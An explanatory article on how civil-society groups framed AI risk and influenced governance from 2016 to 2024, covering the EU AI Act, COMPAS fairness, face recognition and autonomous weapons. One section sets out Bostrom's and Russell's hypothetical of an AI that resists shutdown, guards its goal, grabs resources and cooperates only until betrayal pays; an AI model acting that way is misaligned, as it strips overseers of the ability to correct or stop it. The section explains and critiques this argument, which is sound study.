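# How civil society's framings of AI risk shaped early AI governance, 2016–2024

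## Risk framings, the groups that used them, and how EU law is made

Early AI governance consists of the laws, guidelines and court rulings that public authorities used to try to control artificial intelligence between about 2016 and 2024. Civil society organisations, which are groups outside government and business, took part from the start and disagreed about what the danger was. Some described AI as a threat to privacy, equality and fair treatment, while others described it as a possible threat to human survival. The main law of the period is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU published in July 2024.

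The disagreement mattered in practice because each description of the danger implied a different kind of law. If the harm is a family losing its benefits because of a faulty score, the family needs a right of appeal, or perhaps a ban on the software. Concern about a future system that nobody can control leads instead to limits on the companies building the largest models. It is hard to determine whether either description changed the law.

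### What a risk framing is

A risk framing is a way of describing a danger that covers what the problem is, who causes it, why it is wrong and what to do about it. These four parts come from the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote in *Framing* (1993) that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In his example, American reporters covering foreign news during the cold war picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

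A framing influences people as much by what it omits as by what it includes. To make this point, Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as letting 400 die, 22 percent chose it. A framing can also omit possible remedies. Entman argued that American news coverage before the Gulf War of 1991 presented the choice as war soon or sanctions that would probably be followed by war. Because the coverage hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, he argued, few people supported it and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

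Entman added two cautions that matter for AI. A text need not contain all four parts, and finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone.

### Four kinds of group, two AI systems

Digital-rights groups defend privacy, equality and free expression in technology. They include Access Now, the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch, and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of associations with an office in Brussels. Development organisations are the UN agencies, aid donors and charities concerned with poverty and lower-income countries. Litigators are lawyers and NGOs that bring court cases to change how governments or companies use automated systems. Existential-risk groups, such as the Future of Life Institute (FLI), worry mainly that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity.

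Suppose a city's welfare office buys software that scores every claimant for likely fraud, and sends investigators to those with the highest scores. A digital-rights group would see surveillance, and also discrimination, because if past investigations concentrated on poor districts, the records will show more fraud there and investigators will be sent back. The group would blame the authority that chose the tool and the data, and ask for a ban or strict legal duties. A litigator could agree with all of this but would still need a claimant who lost money, a defendant, and a rule that the defendant broke. A development organisation might be more concerned about the same software in a country with patchy records, where people missing from the database lose support altogether.

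An existential-risk group would have little to say about the welfare office. At most, the group would see the tool as a small instance of the control problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what people want. That diagnosis is technical and gives the claimant no remedy.

The existential-risk framing applies fully to large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions or produce computer code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which uses this framing, warns that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals "will be able to destroy us". *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares MIRI's text with one from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's present harms and is closer to the digital-rights groups. MIRI wants an international effort to halt AI development or regulate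 it strictly. DAIR wants technology that serves marginalised communities, and defends refusing harmful systems even when engineers could build them. Both institutes accept that some systems should not be built, though they are concerned about quite different dangers.

The entries below are typical arguments in simplified form, and no single organisation held all of them.

| System | Group | Problem | Cause | Why it is wrong | Remedy |
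|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scoring | Digital-rights groups | Biased surveillance of claimants | Authority's choice of tool and data | Breach of privacy and equality | Ban or strict duties |
| Fraud scoring | Litigators | Unexplained loss of a benefit | Authority's breach of existing law | No fair hearing | Court order |
| Fraud scoring | Development organisations | Exclusion of people missing from records | Imported software, weak public services | Deeper poverty | Local control, public investment |
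| Fraud scoring | Existential-risk groups | Badly specified goal, on a small scale | Difficulty of putting human aims into code | Real but recoverable harm | Usually none specific |
| Language model | Digital-rights groups | Biased output, misuse of personal data | Developer's data and design choices | Breach of privacy and equality | Duties on developers |
| Language model | Litigators | Damage to an identifiable person | Developer's breach of existing law | Injury without redress | Damages or deletion of data |
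| Language model | Development organisations | Missing languages, low-paid data work | Control by firms in a few rich countries | Exploitation and exclusion | Shared access, labour standards |
| Language model | Existential-risk groups | Loss of human control over later models | Unsolved technical problem, race between companies | Threat to everyone, including future people | Halt or strict limits |

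The existential-risk groups are mostly absent from debates about fraud scoring, so they and the other groups have little to dispute there except attention and money. On language models, all four could support binding duties on developers, each for its own reasons. Those differences need not prevent a coalition, which requires agreement only on the last column.

### Why the labels are approximate

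Public debate usually sorts these groups into two camps, "AI ethics" for present harms and "AI safety" for future catastrophe. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call this a false binary. In the stereotype, the ethics camp traces harm to society and dismisses talk of powerful AI as hype, while the safety camp believes such talk and treats the danger as a technical problem. The vocabulary is also misleading, since bias is called a "near-term" problem but will be around for the foreseeable future. Someone the police wrongly single out because of a biased system also has a safety problem in the ordinary sense of the word.

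Bristow and colleagues also list what the camps share, including support for many of the same policy proposals and the belief that technology companies rarely take responsibility seriously. In their view, the real differences are that safety researchers give much more weight to the chance that AI agents will escape human control, and tend to count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to prioritize the people who already carry the heaviest burdens. Many participants fit neither description, including open-source developers, security professionals, investors and people in what the paper calls the majority world. The paper is an essay, not a survey, and it omits some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check every attribution.

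Oldenburg and Papyshev add a third camp to existential-risk advocates and critical scholars: accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster with less regulation. This helps only a little, because they read one manifesto-style text for each camp, which shows that the positions exist but not how many people hold them. They also cite a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which found that different kinds of stakeholder framed their concerns in distinct ways. That is better evidence that framings at least roughly followed organisational lines.

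Organisations, like people, can fit more than one category. A digital-rights group is also a litigator while it is taking a ministry to court, and a UN agency may work on both poverty and human rights. The objection to a division into two camps is therefore right about people and mostly right about organisations. It is weaker for documents, because an open letter or a proposed amendment usually makes a definite request, which a reader can classify whatever its signatories believe about other issues.

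### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents national governments, must then agree on an identical text. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that each may amend the proposal, and that the Council may agree on a political position, its "general approach", before Parliament votes. The Council did so on the AI Act in December 2022. Parliament assigned the proposal jointly to its consumer-protection and civil-liberties committees. *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (EPRS, 2023), a note by Parliament's research service, reports that the committees backed substantial changes by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. The three institutions then negotiate the final text in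 a trilogue, a closed negotiation that the EU treaties do not mention. The institutions held 973 trilogue meetings between 2019 and 2024. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes the table the negotiators work from, which has one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Members of Parliament can still propose amendments to the resulting deal, but any change reopens talks with the Council, so most deals pass nearly intact. Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023.

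The Act sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates. Article 5 bans the practices in the top tier. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, among them social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in education, and, with exceptions, police use of live remote biometric identification in public places. An amendment in 2026 added the ninth, which covers AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, are legal but subject to duties that include risk management, documentation and human oversight. Systems in the next tier are subject only to transparency duties, and the many remaining systems are unregulated by the Act. General-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many tasks, has a separate chapter, which EPRS's *AI Act* (2025) describes as regulating models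 by their capabilities. The most capable models are classed as carrying "systemic risk" and are subject to extra duties. The welfare office's scoring tool would probably be high-risk, because it affects access to an essential public service. The language model would come under the separate chapter.

This procedure gives campaigners several points at which to influence a law. *David and Goliath* (2019), a paper on privacy lobbying in the EU, points out that the institutions call for different lobbying strategies. It also notes that industry and civil society were on opposite sides in the consultation on the EU's privacy rules. On AI, civil society was also divided internally, so a victory for "civil society" may have benefited only part of it.

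### How to tell whether a group influenced a law

A group has influence when its preferences help cause the outcome. The political scientist Andreas Dür reviewed three ways to detect influence: tracing a decision step by step, asking participants which groups had influence, and measuring how closely the result matches what each group wanted. For a law like the AI Act, these methods draw on four kinds of evidence.

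Matching wording is the easiest evidence of influence to collect. A group publishes a proposed amendment, similar wording appears in Parliament's text, and the group takes the credit. But the members may have agreed already, or a stronger lobby may have asked for the same thing. A poor match is no more conclusive. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) points out that a group that seems to have lost may have blocked something worse. Counting how many demands were met can also mislead, because a group that wins only a fifth of its points has done well if those were the points it cared about.

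Timing is more useful for ruling out claims of influence than for confirming them. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of the most powerful models. The letter cannot have first brought general-purpose AI into the negotiations on the Act, because the Council's position of December 2022 had already proposed some requirements for such systems, as EPRS records. It may still have affected what Parliament did three months after the letter, but the dates alone cannot show whether it did. The amount of lobbying is not reliable evidence of influence either, because a group that shaped the Commission's proposal before publication may have no reason to lobby afterwards.

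Insiders can fill such gaps, but their memories are imperfect and they have a stake in the account they give. Lobbyists claim to have had an impact, while officials claim to have acted independently. Dür reports that in EU trade policy, NGOs complained that they were weak compared with business, while business lobbyists complained that NGOs were powerful. Researchers also tend to interview whoever is easiest to reach, often Commission officials in Brussels who have their own reading of events.

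The remaining comparison is with what would probably have happened anyway. This comes closest to answering the causal question, but nobody can observe what would have happened, so a researcher has to reconstruct it from earlier drafts, public opinion and the positions of other actors. One shortcut is to compare every pair of actors and give a point to the one whose position was closer to the final decision, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* actors, or 45 for ten. This method underestimates the influence of actors with extreme positions. A group that demands a halt to AI development will end up far from almost any law that passes, even if its campaign moved the law a long way.

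Dür recommends combining methods because their errors tend to go in opposite directions. Step-by-step tracing probably finds too little influence, since one missing document breaks the chain of evidence, while comparing what groups wanted with what they got probably finds too much. Trilogues make tracing more likely to miss influence. In a 2018 judgment that Del Monte quotes, an EU court noted "the absence of detailed and uniform minutes" of these meetings. A journalist published the AI Act's four-column table in January 2024, which helped in tracing the wording, but such a table cannot show who persuaded whom.

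Academic authors can also claim more influence than their evidence supports. Oldenburg and Papyshev state that critical AI scholarship informed the AI Act, which is plausible, but a reading of three manifestos could not establish it. Campaign groups have stronger reasons to misstate their influence. They may exaggerate it to show members that their work matters, or play down a success to avoid provoking a counter-campaign. Their accounts are still useful because they often contain dates, drafts and names of meetings that nobody else recorded. A claim of success needs support from someone who gets no credit for it, such as an opposing negotiator, or from a draft that predates the campaign. A press release from a coalition ally adds very little support.

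## Biased algorithms and face recognition become human-rights issues (2016–2019)

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, published an investigation of COMPAS, commercial software that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. The reporters concluded that the scores were biased against black defendants. Over the next three years campaigners used findings like this, first to demand fairer systems and later to demand that public bodies stop using some systems.

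### ProPublica's test of COMPAS

The reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because the county used the scores when deciding whom to release before trial and the state has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the county sheriff supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. The reporters then searched public records for new arrests up to April 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in about 4 percent.

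COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more, which the software labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and it counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The main results cover 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, 45 percent of black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) had a medium or high score, making them false positives. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had a low score, making them false negatives.

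Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis and preferred to measure how often defendants with a given score reoffended. This is useful because a judge looking at a high score does not yet know who will reoffend. According to ProPublica's own tables, 63 percent of black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 59 percent of white defendants. Near-equality on this measure is called predictive parity, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed that COMPAS had it at the relevant cutoffs. Some critics also thought that ProPublica had set the cutoff too low, but when the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more, the racial gap in false positives grew to three to one.

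*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later showed that ProPublica had mistakenly dropped people with less than two years of records if they had not reoffended, but kept them if they had. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36 to 45 percent. The mistake hardly affects the error rates behind the charge of bias. The false positive rate, for instance, depends only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. But the mistake probably made both the 63 and 59 percent in Northpointe's defence too high.

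Changing the statistical measure does not solve the harder problem that an arrest is not the same as a crime. ProPublica quoted Canadian researchers who had studied another risk score and suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of true reoffending. As with the welfare office's fraud records, closer policing of black neighbourhoods would make their residents appear riskier, both in the software's scores and in any test of those scores.

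### Why a score cannot be fair in both senses

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers, and no redesign of the score would have satisfied both. A small invented example shows why.

In a hypothetical example, 50 of the 100 defendants in group A will reoffend, as will 30 of the 100 in group B. These shares are the groups' base rates. A tool rates each defendant as high or low risk. In both groups, 60 percent of people rated high risk reoffend, and 20 percent of those rated low risk do. The tool is called calibrated because each rating corresponds to the same reoffending rate in both groups. To match the base rates, it has to rate 75 people in group A as high risk but only 25 in group B.

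| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend | 25, of whom 15 reoffend |
| Rated low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend | 75, of whom 15 reoffend |
| False positive rate | 30 of 50 = 60% | 10 of 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 15 of 30 = 50% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get a high rating as a similar person in group B, although the ratings are equally reliable in both groups.

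The designers could instead equalise the errors, so that in each group the tool wrongly flags 20 percent of the people who will not reoffend and misses 40 percent of those who will. In group A it would flag 30 reoffenders and 10 others, so a high rating would mean a 75 percent chance of reoffending. In group B it would flag 18 reoffenders and 14 others, so the same rating would mean a 56 percent chance. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same rating differently according to their group.

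Chouldechova expressed the conflict in one equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The middle term is the ratio of mistaken flags to correct ones, so when PPV is 60 percent, there are two mistaken flags for every three correct ones. If PPV is the same for both groups but *p* is not, at least one of the error rates must differ. In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so some imbalance was unavoidable. Barenstein's correction would lower both percentages, but it would remove the conflict only if it made them equal.

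Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with any number of levels. Their three conditions were calibration, equal average scores across groups among people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires something close to one of those two situations. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human estimates.

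Mathematics does not determine which condition to give up. Chouldechova connected the choice to how a court uses the score. If a high score leads to a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people in one group who would not reoffend receive that penalty more often. But if a high score leads to extra help, it may be a benefit. The dispute about a formula thus became partly about whether courts should use such scores, and for what purposes. Wisconsin's supreme court had to consider these questions in *State v. Loomis* (2016).

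The investigation also stimulated research on fairness in machine learning, the method by which software learns patterns from data, according to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021). The new field soon had its own conference, and its first proceedings included an audit that extended the question of bias from court software to facial analysis.

### The Gender Shades audit

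*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. This differs from face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. Two existing test collections consisted mainly of lighter-skinned people (80 and 86 percent), so a product could do well on them and still fail for many darker-skinned people.

The researchers therefore built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist classified the faces on the six-type Fitzpatrick skin scale, and the researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and May 2017 they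 tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

| Error rate, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. They found much the same pattern. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on South African men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 24 percent of darker-skinned women. The audit could not establish the cause because the companies did not describe their training data. Buolamwini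 and Gebru thought that facial shape or ways of presenting gender might matter as well as skin colour.

These error rates were out of date by the following year. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that all three companies had released new versions. Errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's product, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that public criticism made companies act, but the comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured Amazon's earlier performance.

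Face recognition has become much more accurate since then, but large differences between groups remain. The main evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests products that companies submit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the best system for comparing two mugshots in March 2026 missed about one in 500 true matches when set to allow one false match in a million. But among ten leading systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men.

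Those ratios need some caution because photographs from different countries may differ in camera or lighting. The chief scientist of one leading company put the racial difference in practice at a factor of about 1.5. But poor photographs cannot be the whole explanation. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, which can happen if the training images include too few people from one group. The gap also varies between algorithms. NIST (2019) found that in searches of a large database, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

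Facial recognition software in daily use can perform much worse than the best available. In December 2025 the British government published a test of the system police use to search some 19 million custody photographs. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one of the less strict settings, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for black people. For black women it was 9.9 percent.

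### The Toronto Declaration

An audit can show that a product works badly for some people without establishing who has obligations to them. Amnesty International and Access Now addressed those obligations in the Toronto Declaration, *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, launched on 16 May 2018 at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. More than 30 experts had worked on the text together the day before, according to Access Now (2018), and Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed it at the launch.

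Much of the public discussion at the time was about AI ethics, and various bodies had published voluntary principles for developers. The drafters thought human rights law was a better basis because it was "universal, binding and actionable". It already identified who had duties and what victims could claim, while a voluntary code might not do either.

If an ethics code committed Northpointe to fairness, the company could still reply that its COMPAS scores were fair by its own measure. Under the Declaration, Broward County would instead have to investigate the software for discrimination before acquiring it and throughout its use. It would also have to disclose that it used the scores, explain how they worked and arrange independent oversight. Northpointe would have to look for discriminatory effects, correct them, report what it had done and submit a risky product to outside audit. Defendants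 who suffered discrimination would be entitled to a remedy, which could include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and a guarantee that it would not happen again.

The argument is stronger for governments than for companies because international human rights law binds states. The Declaration refers to the "obligations" of states and the "responsibilities" of companies, and relies on states to turn those responsibilities into binding national laws. The Declaration is a statement by campaign groups, so a company would not break any law merely by ignoring it.

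Human rights law does not settle the mathematical dispute either. The Declaration uses an international definition of discrimination that covers any distinction based on race whose "purpose or effect" is to impair the equal enjoyment of rights. Unequal false positive rates might meet that definition, and so might a score that means different things for different groups. The Declaration also requires states to "refrain altogether" from using tools that lead to discriminatory outcomes. Read strictly, and given the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, this requirement would rule out almost any risk score wherever arrest rates differ between groups. A court would still have to decide which inequality mattered, but human rights law has an advantage over a voluntary code because a court has the authority to make that decision and can order someone to act.

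Some of the practical demands drew on academic work. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, grew out of a 2016 symposium. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, founded it at New York University in 2017. The Declaration refers to AI Now's framework for assessing the impact of software before public agencies buy it. It also cites the institute's 2017 report to support a rule that states should not use "black box" systems, which nobody can properly scrutinise, in high-risk settings. It cites ProPublica on the dangers of using machine learning in courts. These citations show only what influenced the campaigners, not governments.

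The drafters wanted their work on rights to "complement" earlier work on ethics, and one example they cited was the Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk group.

### From fixing face recognition to banning it

The Declaration already called on companies not to deploy a system if the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. This demand is conditional, so a company can meet it by improving the product.

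For digital-rights groups, making face recognition more accurate could make things worse. The obvious remedy for software that often misidentifies black women is to train it on more pictures of them. Police can then identify black women more reliably, which reduces the danger of a wrongful arrest but also makes it easier to follow someone from camera to camera or to find out who attended a protest. Buolamwini and Gebru noted that American police face-recognition networks included at least 117 million people and that African Americans were more likely to be the subject of searches. They wrote that accountability should go beyond accuracy to include consent and redress, which their audit did not examine.

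A 2018 dispute shows how easily a complaint about errors can turn into a discussion of settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, disproportionately people of colour. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, while the company recommended 99 percent for police work. Amazon added that the choice of mugshots might have caused the racial pattern. The ACLU objected that a product with such a default and so little guidance was dangerous anyway. This objection was reasonable, but a company could satisfy it by changing the default.

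Greater accuracy may not reduce the number of mistakes if police also run more searches. A police force that runs 10,000 searches, with one false match in every 1,000, produces 10 false matches. If the error rate falls to one in 10,000 but the force runs a million searches, it produces 100.

Campaigners' fears later came true in Britain. In its *Summary* (2025) of the test of the police database, the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant differences between demographic groups. It did not propose to end the searches, which number about 25,000 a month. Police had resisted even the more modest aim of accuracy. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces had earlier persuaded officials to let them keep a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more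 accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted eight to one in May 2019 to bar city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California passed their own bans that summer. The San Francisco ordinance was based partly on the danger of racial injustice, but also on the principle that people should be able to live without continuous government monitoring, an objection that better software could not remove. The ban did not cover private companies or federal agencies, and the city's police were not using the technology at the time, so it had little immediate effect on them. European digital-rights groups later made a similar demand in their Reclaim Your Face campaign.

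Andrus and colleagues observed in 2021 that fairness researchers were also increasingly willing to discuss cases, such as police face recognition, where people did not want a technical solution.

The main argument against a ban is that face recognition has benefits and that careless use causes much of the harm. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In the United States, Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. The police had no corroborating evidence. The Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine such wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of black people. The federation recommends better testing, strict rules for operators, and restrictions where the likely harm exceeds the benefit. Those measures might well have protected Gatlin.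 But the federation deliberately left mass surveillance out of its report, and the case for a complete ban depends mostly on that.

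## Existential-risk groups enter policy and join a campaign against autonomous weapons (2014–2018)

While digital-rights groups collected evidence about software that courts and police already used, a smaller community of philosophers, computer scientists and donors worried about future AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, developed much of the theory behind their concerns. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others founded in 2014, brought that theory to AI researchers and then to governments. FLI also campaigned against weapons that choose their own targets, as did Human Rights Watch.

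### Why a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) based the argument on two claims. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, not wisdom or kindness. A machine could therefore outthink every human and want only to calculate the digits of pi. The thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom did not suggest that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, though he thought a goal like calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than concern for human welfare.

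The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones. Bostrom listed staying in existence, protecting the final goal from alteration, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. The pi machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even without a fear of death, because it would then calculate fewer digits. It also has a reason to take materials and energy that people are using, because it could calculate more digits with more computers. Even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could finish the job and then keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each recount would make success slightly more certain and the machine has no other goal.

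If this is right, good behaviour is poor evidence of safety. The pi machine would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits. Bostrom wrote that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to produce more digits by destroying humanity.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, explained how designers might set a dangerous goal by accident. He was replying to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which compared the fear of an AI takeover to religious superstition. Russell pointed out that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. A machine that controls a city's traffic lights solely to get ambulances to hospital quickly might hold every other road at red all day. Engineers can add other drivers to the objective,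 but they would have to do the same for everything else that people value, and a more capable machine would be better at exploiting whatever they forgot.

Russell thought a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal chance of disaster was enough, without proof that disaster would follow, because a highly capable system could do irreversible harm. Existential-risk groups often made this case using expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A programme that cut the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 would save, on average, 80,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Counting another 8 trillion people who might live later raises the figure to about 80 million. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* recounts Bostrom's argument that, for people who accept such totals, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".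 Forethought rejects this conclusion even if the far future matters most, because many other projects could have a similar expected value.

The argument's weak point is the probability, which nobody can measure. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that expected-value calculations are hard to justify under so much uncertainty and depart from good practice in climate science and disaster planning. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Many of the papers tied loss of control to machines gaining consciousness or similar mental states. That criticism does not apply to Bostrom's pi machine, which needs no consciousness, or to Russell, who had explicitly set consciousness aside. Bareis and colleagues also searched only journals, which left out the books and online essays where much of the debate took place.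 Bostrom's own qualifications are more of a problem for the argument. His case for unlimited resource acquisition is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, and he conceded that competition between several such machines would complicate it in ways nobody yet understood.

Even readers who accept the whole argument for existential risk from AI cannot point to a victim, anyone to hold responsible or an existing product to ban, whereas readers of ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS could. This affected what the groups first asked for.

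### Research money and principles before laws

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to identify promising research, and the organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. FLI shared the cost with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* by the centre's director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed the resulting open letter, which called for safe and beneficial AI and listed research priorities. Elon Musk then paid for a $10 million research programme, which FLI administered. *The Future of AI* (2016), a conference notice from the American Association for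 the Advancement of Science, lists economics and philosophy among its subjects as well as safety technology.

This programme deliberately excluded legislation. Russell had observed in 2014 that nobody in the field was calling for regulation of basic research, which he considered infeasible and, given AI's potential benefits, misdirected. He wanted researchers to change the field's goal from building intelligence to building intelligence provably aligned with human values. Nobody had yet invented a method for doing this, so legislators could hardly require companies to use one.

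The expected timetable also favoured research. According to an article in Pressenza, most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico meeting guessed that machines would reach human level before 2060. The article's case for starting the necessary safety work at once was that it might take decades. The researchers were not a neutral sample, since they had accepted an invitation to discuss AI's dangers, but the argument required only a fair chance that they were right. FLI also depended on researchers' goodwill and would probably have lost signatures if it had demanded regulation of their laboratories.

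Two years later FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles. Several thousand AI researchers signed them. Some principles concerned highly advanced systems, but others covered privacy, liberty and shared prosperity. One was that any autonomous system involved in a court decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority could check. GeekWire connected this principle to the controversy over biased sentencing software. It would have reduced the secrecy around COMPAS, but it would not have settled whether unequal false positive rates were acceptable, and it gave defendants no remedy.

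The principle on weapons, as published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), states that an "arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided", but it does not specify who must avoid it. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, a critique by a signatory of FLI's earlier letter on weapons, objected that without transparency the public "has to trust technology elites" to follow the principles and resolve their ambiguities sensibly. A California resolution listed on LegiScan recites the principles, but this kind of resolution expresses a legislature's opinion and creates no duties.

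In February 2018 researchers from Bostrom's institute, the Cambridge centre, the AI laboratory OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead authors were Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, also took part. The report focused on how people might misuse AI within about five years and left aside machines that escape control. Its examples included fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient, drone attacks, and the use of fake video and automated surveillance in politics.

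The report's recommendations were still mild: policymakers should work more closely with technical researchers, and researchers should consider misuse before publishing, borrow methods from computer security and bring more kinds of people into the discussion. But its subject had moved far from the pi machine, towards dangers that rights groups recognised. The existential-risk groups had already gone further on autonomous weapons and called for legal restrictions.

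### Two arguments for the same ban

Lethal autonomous weapons select and kill targets without a human decision about each attack. Human Rights Watch argued against them in *Losing Humanity* in 2012, and launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with other organisations the following year.

Campaigners argued first from international humanitarian law, the rules that govern the conduct of war. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, or weigh civilian harm against military advantage. It also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing, since a court cannot punish a machine and might be unable to establish that the commander or programmer intended the result. Campaigners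 also objected that killing by machine violates human dignity, because a machine cannot understand the value of the life it takes.

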